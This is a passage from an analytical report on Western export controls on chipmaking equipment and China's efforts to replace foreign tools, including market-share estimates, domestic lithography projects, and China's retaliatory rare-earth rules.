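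Stockpiling foreign tools gives fabs time to wait for Chinese tools to improve. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and of ASM, a Dutch maker of deposition tools, told investors that Chinese customers would probably buy less while they "digest" what they already had. Many of the machines were probably still waiting to be installed. But a fab with spare foreign tools has less need for Chinese ones, so stockpiling may have held back Chinese toolmakers' sales for a few years.

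### Estimates of the Chinese share

Every estimate shows that Chinese toolmakers are gaining ground at home, but the figures for a single year can differ by half or more.

| Source of the estimate | Earlier share | Latest share |
|---|---|---|
| Allen | | 9.6% (2023) |
| Bernstein, a broker | Under 10% (2021), 15% (2023) | Over 25% (2026) |
| Yole Group | 8% (2021) | 23.2% (2025) |
| China Semiconductor Industry Association | 25% (2024) | 35% (2025) |

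One reason is that sources disagree on what to count. Tom's Hardware describes the association's 35% as the share of tools in use at Chinese fabs, while 24/7 Wall St.'s *China's Semiconductor Equipment Companies Gain Share Despite U.S. Sanctions* (2026) treats the remaining 65% as imports' share of sales that year. The second reading is more plausible. Tools last many years, so Chinese tools' share of those in use should lag well behind their share of new purchases, and 35% in use would imply a much higher share of recent sales. The first reading could still be right if the association counted machines rather than their value, since Chinese tools tend to be cheaper.

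Estimates can also cover different kinds of equipment. Some include machines for packaging and testing chips, and company accounts can include other products. Industry sources told Allen that about 18% of NAURA's revenue came from its battery and solar businesses. CSET's data, by contrast, could undercount chipmaking tools because it leaves out those that a conglomerate builds only for itself, which may include machines that Huawei's affiliates make for Huawei's network of fabs.

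Chinese toolmakers' share also depends on foreign sales. If they sell $6 billion of machines a year while foreign companies sell $44 billion, part of it for stockpiles, the Chinese share is 12%. If the stockpiling stops and foreign sales fall to $24 billion, the share rises to 20%, even though Chinese sales haven't changed. Some of the recent rise probably happened this way.

Comparing the 35% with the 2015 roadmap's 30% target for 2025 is also misleading, because that target was for tools that make 20 to 14 nanometre chips, while most of the Chinese tools sold are probably for older types of chip.

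The differences between tool types are larger than the differences between estimates. CSET measures Chinese companies' share of world sales:

| Tool type | Chinese share of world sales, 2024 | Change since 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing simple chips | 69% | Up 24 points |
| Dry stripping, which removes the light-sensitive coating | 35% | Up 17 points |
| Dry etching | 11% | Up 9 points |
| Deposition, all types | 7% | Up about 5 points |
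| Deposition one atomic layer at a time | Under 1% | No gain |
| Lithography for older chips, using i-line light | 4% | Little change |
| All lithography | Close to zero | Negligible |

A rough conversion turns these into shares of the Chinese market, on the assumption that Chinese companies sell almost everything at home:

**Share of home market ≈ share of world sales ÷ China's share of world purchases**

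Chinese buyers provided 39% of the five largest toolmakers' revenue in 2024. If they also bought 39% of every type of tool, Chinese companies held about 28% of the home market for dry etching (11 ÷ 0.39) and 18% for deposition (7 ÷ 0.39). The industry association put both shares above 40% in 2025. A year of fast growth could explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it.

NAURA has risen fastest in the world rankings. China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026) reports that it moved from eighth place in 2022 to fifth in 2025, behind ASML, Applied, Lam and Tokyo Electron. The ranking probably leaves out inspection tools, because KLA, which makes them, is not among those four even though its revenue is about twice NAURA's.

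### Chinese lithography machines

In July 2026, Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology, a state-owned company founded in 2023 with 7 billion yuan of capital, began producing China's first domestically made immersion DUV machines. It had absorbed teams from SMEE and Yuliangsheng, the SiCarrier affiliate whose prototype SMIC was testing in 2025. Aishengna planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*. Days later, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that the company had delivered the first five to fabs for trials.

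This puts China about a year behind the 2015 roadmap for building such a machine, but further behind in having one that fabs can rely on. Analysts at JP Morgan said that yield, overlay, speed and reliability over thousands of wafers matter more than a handful of deliveries. Even if all 20 machines planned for 2027 worked as well as ASML's, they would replace less than a quarter of the roughly 90 that China has been importing each year. Still, they give China a starting point if imports stop.

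The EUV project is at a much earlier stage. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a prototype early that year. Former ASML engineers built it, some under false names, and Huawei coordinated the companies and institutes involved. The machine filled nearly a whole factory floor because the team had made it much larger than ASML's to get enough power. It produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip.

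Components can get past controls on finished machines, as they did for the prototype. The team salvaged some parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand from ASML's suppliers, sometimes through intermediary companies that hid the final buyer. Two people told Reuters that the prototype also used export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. Nikon declined to comment, and Canon said it was not aware of such reports. The salvaged machines may not have been EUV systems, since ASML says it has never sold one to a customer in China. Banks regularly auction old chipmaking equipment, and ASML lithography tools were still appearing in Chinese auctions in October 2025.

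Optics were the main weakness, because the researchers could not get mirrors as good as Zeiss's. The government wanted working chips from the prototype by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took 18 years to go from its first EUV prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019. Chinese engineers know that such a machine works and have former ASML staff to explain it, but five years would still be very fast.

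Huawei confirmed in October 2026 that China was developing EUV machines but gave no date, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). Around the same time, the start-up Langdao Silex exhibited a 15-watt EUV light source. ASML's suppliers had reached a similar output by about 2012, but Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* cautions that Langdao seems to have measured the power at the plasma, before the mirrors absorb some of it. ASML's later machines started with at least 125 watts, which was still too little for mass production.

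Langdao says that 90% of its light source is Chinese-made. The rest is mainly key parts that it has trouble importing, its staff told 聯合新聞網 (*陸產EUV光源樣機現身了 朗道燧岩展出高端曝光機心臟*). Chinese suppliers can make those parts too, but theirs are less stable. Langdao expects to need three to five years to reach commercial production, so restrictions on these parts may be delaying it despite the Chinese substitutes.

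Huawei is also trying to get around the need for EUV. Reinsch and colleagues call this "design-around", as opposed to "design-out", which means replacing an American tool with a similar one from elsewhere. Huawei's newest phone chip uses a layout called Logic Folding that shortens the paths signals travel. The company expects such methods to give its chips the transistor density of a conventional 1.4-nanometre process by 2031, but this is its own target, and denser layouts don't fix low yields.

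### Do controls speed up substitution?

*China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* (Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell, CSIS, 2026) argues that the controls clearly accelerated China's drive for self-reliance. The state had supported Chinese toolmakers since 2014, but they still held only 10–15% of the home market before the controls because fabs didn't want their products. The controls made foreign suppliers look unreliable, so fabs became willing to buy Chinese tools, which decades of government pressure had not achieved. Another CSIS paper reaches a different conclusion.

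Allen accepts that the controls made Chinese leaders and companies more eager to replace foreign tools, but doubts that eagerness alone produced faster progress. Research spending at the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers was already growing very rapidly after 2015, and that growth slowed somewhat after 2021. China also came to dominate solar cell manufacturing equipment, to which the United States applied no controls. And the later chip controls deprived Chinese toolmakers of American parts and expert advice.

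The best evidence for the first view comes from Allen's own paper. In 2019, when no significant American controls applied to it, YMTC began a campaign to remove American technology, with more than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers working on it full time. YMTC feared losing its American supplies, as the telecoms firm ZTE had in 2018. So the threat of controls can speed up substitution before any control exists, and suspending a rule later is unlikely to reverse that substitution.

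The timing of sales could help separate the two explanations. If controls caused the rise, growth in Chinese toolmakers' yuan sales should have sped up after October 2022, and by more than growth in the whole market. Bernstein's figures show no obvious jump. They imply gains of roughly three percentage points a year between 2021 and 2023 and slightly more since. But October 2022 is not a clean starting point, because companies like YMTC were reacting from 2018 or 2019 onwards. Polishing tools do show a jump in 2023, though one company succeeding for reasons unrelated to the controls could have caused it.

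Spending is harder to interpret. The Big Fund's 2019 round was 47% larger than its first, and its 2024 round was 69% larger than the 2019 round. The government may have been responding to American pressure, the industry may have become able to absorb more money, or both. Knowing how much of each round went to tools that foreign governments had restricted would help separate these explanations.

The most useful evidence on whether controls speed up China's replacement of foreign parts would compare similar parts with and without controls. Suppose Chinese companies hold 10% of the home market for each of two parts that are equally hard to make, and the United States and its allies restrict one. Three years later, the Chinese share is 30% for the restricted part and 22% for the other. The controls would then explain about 8 percentage points of the 20-point rise, and the rest would have happened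 anyway. This would underestimate the effect if fabs were also replacing the unrestricted part because they feared it would be restricted next.

Nobody has published a comparison of Chinese suppliers' market share in restricted and unrestricted parts. The closest case is RF power supplies, where the United States restricts sales and the Chinese share rose between 2023 and 2024. There are no matching figures for a part such as vacuum valves, which Swiss suppliers can still sell freely.

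China's progress in replacing foreign tools seems to depend more on how hard each tool is to make than on export controls. Chinese companies took over the testing of simple chips, where controls have played little part, and have sold no EUV machine after seven years of a complete ban. The controls probably persuaded fabs to buy Chinese etching, deposition and cleaning tools that already worked tolerably well, but they have not yet led to a competitive version of any tool that was far beyond Chinese toolmakers' abilities.

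*Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), by a pseudonymous lithography engineer with 30 years' experience, makes the strongest argument for continuing some sales. It argues that Nikon builds immersion scanners as good as ASML's but still can't get them into advanced fabs, and that Aishengna will struggle for the same reason as long as Chinese fabs can buy some ASML machines. A complete ban would give Aishengna customers with no alternative, and ending ASML's servicing could also give Aishengna access to ASML's machines and their data. But Beijing can order fabs to buy Chinese tools anyway, and already seems to be doing so.

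Controls on tools and controls on parts affect Chinese suppliers differently. A ban on foreign etchers gives NAURA customers, and if Japanese power supplies and chucks remain available, NAURA can build the machines to serve them. A ban on the parts hurts NAURA but creates a market for companies such as Hengyunchang that make substitutes. The present rules restrict many foreign tools and few foreign parts, which is close to the best combination for a Chinese toolmaker.

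### What foreign toolmakers have lost

So far the controls have changed where foreign toolmakers earn their money more than how much they earn. ASML's Chinese sales were €9.52 billion in 2025, or 29% of its total revenue, according to Global Times. The 33% often quoted for that year appears to exclude servicing. ASML's forecasts for 2026 imply that Chinese sales will fall only about 6%, to about €8.9 billion, while sales elsewhere grow by about half, mainly because of AI.

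American toolmakers' sales in China fell more clearly. Applied Materials earned about 30% of its revenue there in the year to October 2025, down from 37% the year before, or from about $10 billion to $8.5 billion. When the affiliates rule came out, Applied estimated it would cut the following year's revenue by another $600 million, or roughly 2%. The suspension of the rule a few weeks later spared the company most of that loss.

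Toolmakers have so far increased their research spending, despite fears that losing Chinese sales would leave them less money for it. Applied Materials raised its spending from about $3.2 billion to $3.6 billion in the year its Chinese sales fell. ASML spent about €4.7 billion in 2025, up from €4.3 billion, and Tokyo Electron raised its spending by nearly a quarter, to about ¥250 billion, in the year to March 2025.

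A total ban on sales to China would have cost ASML about €3.8 billion in profit in 2025, assuming the 40 cents of profit per euro of sales used earlier. That is four-fifths of its research budget, but ASML could have absorbed the loss without cutting research, because its operating income after research spending was about €11.4 billion. Shareholders would have received much less. Smaller companies with a larger share of sales in China have less room to absorb such a loss, and so would ASML if demand for AI chips collapsed.

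The controls also moved work out of the United States. In 2016 the three big American toolmakers sold China about 1.1 times as much equipment as the United States exported there. By 2024 the ratio was 3.1, which suggests that around two-thirds of their Chinese sales shipped from other countries. Chinese customers have also asked suppliers to take American citizens off their orders. The December 2024 rules on foreign-made tools reduced the legal advantage of shipping from Singapore or Malaysia, but the toolmakers still have factories there.

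Toolmakers have also become more exposed to decisions in Beijing. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that each of the five largest more than doubled the share of its worldwide revenue that came from Chinese state-owned companies between 2022 and 2024. State-owned fabs are much less likely than private ones to ignore government hints to buy Chinese tools.

### China's own extraterritorial rules

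China has started to claim authority over foreign-made goods, much as the United States does. In December 2024, the day after the American rules on foreign-made tools came out, China's commerce ministry banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It said that anyone in any country who passed Chinese supplies of them on to American buyers would be legally liable. China also refines most of the world's rare earths, including those in the magnets that move a lithography machine's stages.

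The ministry went much further on 9 October 2025, ten days after the United States announced the affiliates rule. Its new rules would have required a Chinese licence for some foreign-made products, including certain magnets, if Chinese rare earths on its list made up at least 0.1% of their value. A Japanese company selling a $1,000 magnet to Germany would have needed a licence if the magnet contained $1 worth of Chinese dysprosium. The rules would also have required a licence for rare-earth products made abroad with Chinese mining, refining or magnet-making technology.

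| | United States | China, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Content threshold for foreign-made goods | 25% for most goods going to China; zero for some tools | 0.1% for listed rare-earth products |
| Rule that follows technology | Foreign direct product rules | Products made with Chinese rare-earth technology |
| Subsidiaries of listed companies | Covered at 50% ownership (suspended) | Covered at 50% ownership (suspended) |
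| Advanced chips | Logic at 16/14 nm or below; NAND at 128 layers or more | Logic at 14 nm or below; memory at 256 layers or more |

The last row matters most for toolmakers, because the ministry said it would examine case by case any application to use the materials for advanced chips or for the tools that make them. Beijing could therefore have delayed magnets for ASML or Applied, and so delayed new fabs in Arizona or Taiwan. It would have had trouble tracing tiny amounts of dysprosium through several countries, just as the Americans have had trouble tracing chips. But it could have refused further supplies to any magnet maker that didn't co-operate.

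The sections on foreign-made goods were due to start on 1 December 2025 but never took effect, because China suspended the October rules for a year from 10 November under the trade truce. It also suspended its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony sales to the United States until 27 November 2026. The latest extension of the truce should keep the October rules on hold until 10 January 2027, though exporters need the ministry's own notices to be sure, particularly for the three metals. The suspension did not cover the licence requirements that China introduced in April 2025 for seven rare earths.

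Under rules from January 2021, China's commerce ministry can also forbid companies from complying with a foreign law it considers unjustified. If a company complies anyway, a Chinese company that loses business as a result can sue it in a Chinese court. If the MATCH Act forced ASML to abandon a contract with SMIC, ASML could face such a claim in China, where it has customers, staff and several hundred machines to maintain.

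### Pressure on Dutch and Japanese companies

In October 2025 China retaliated quickly after the Dutch government intervened in a Chinese-owned chipmaker. On 30 September the government had taken powers over Nexperia, a Nijmegen company that makes cheap, simple chips for cars, citing fears that its owner would move its technology out of Europe. Nexperia's parent, Wingtech, was on the American Entity List, and the affiliates rule had just extended the same restrictions to Nexperia. Within days, Beijing blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which packaged most of its chips. Carmakers in several countries ran short, and Honda cut production. The Dutch minister suspended the order on 19 November, after China had begun to let shipments out again.

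The dispute showed Dutch ministers how refusing ASML's licences might harm other industries, though it wasn't about chipmaking tools. China has been friendlier since the MATCH Act became a threat. When the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, visited Beijing on 25 November 2026, the two governments issued a joint declaration that reaffirmed their consultations on export controls.

Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that Chinese officials had repeatedly threatened severe economic retaliation if Japan further restricted sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment. Toyota privately told Japanese officials that it feared losing access to critical minerals. Japan still announced more controls in January 2025, though the threats may have limited what it was willing to add.

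In January 2026, after a quarrel over Taiwan, China banned exports of dual-use goods to Japan's military and for any use that would strengthen it. The ban also applies to companies in other countries that pass Chinese goods on. The ban, the lists of Japanese organisations and the deposits on dichlorosilane let Beijing put pressure on a Japanese parts maker without mentioning chip controls. A company such as Shinko or NGK could lose access to Chinese materials as well as Chinese customers if Tokyo restricted electrostatic chucks.
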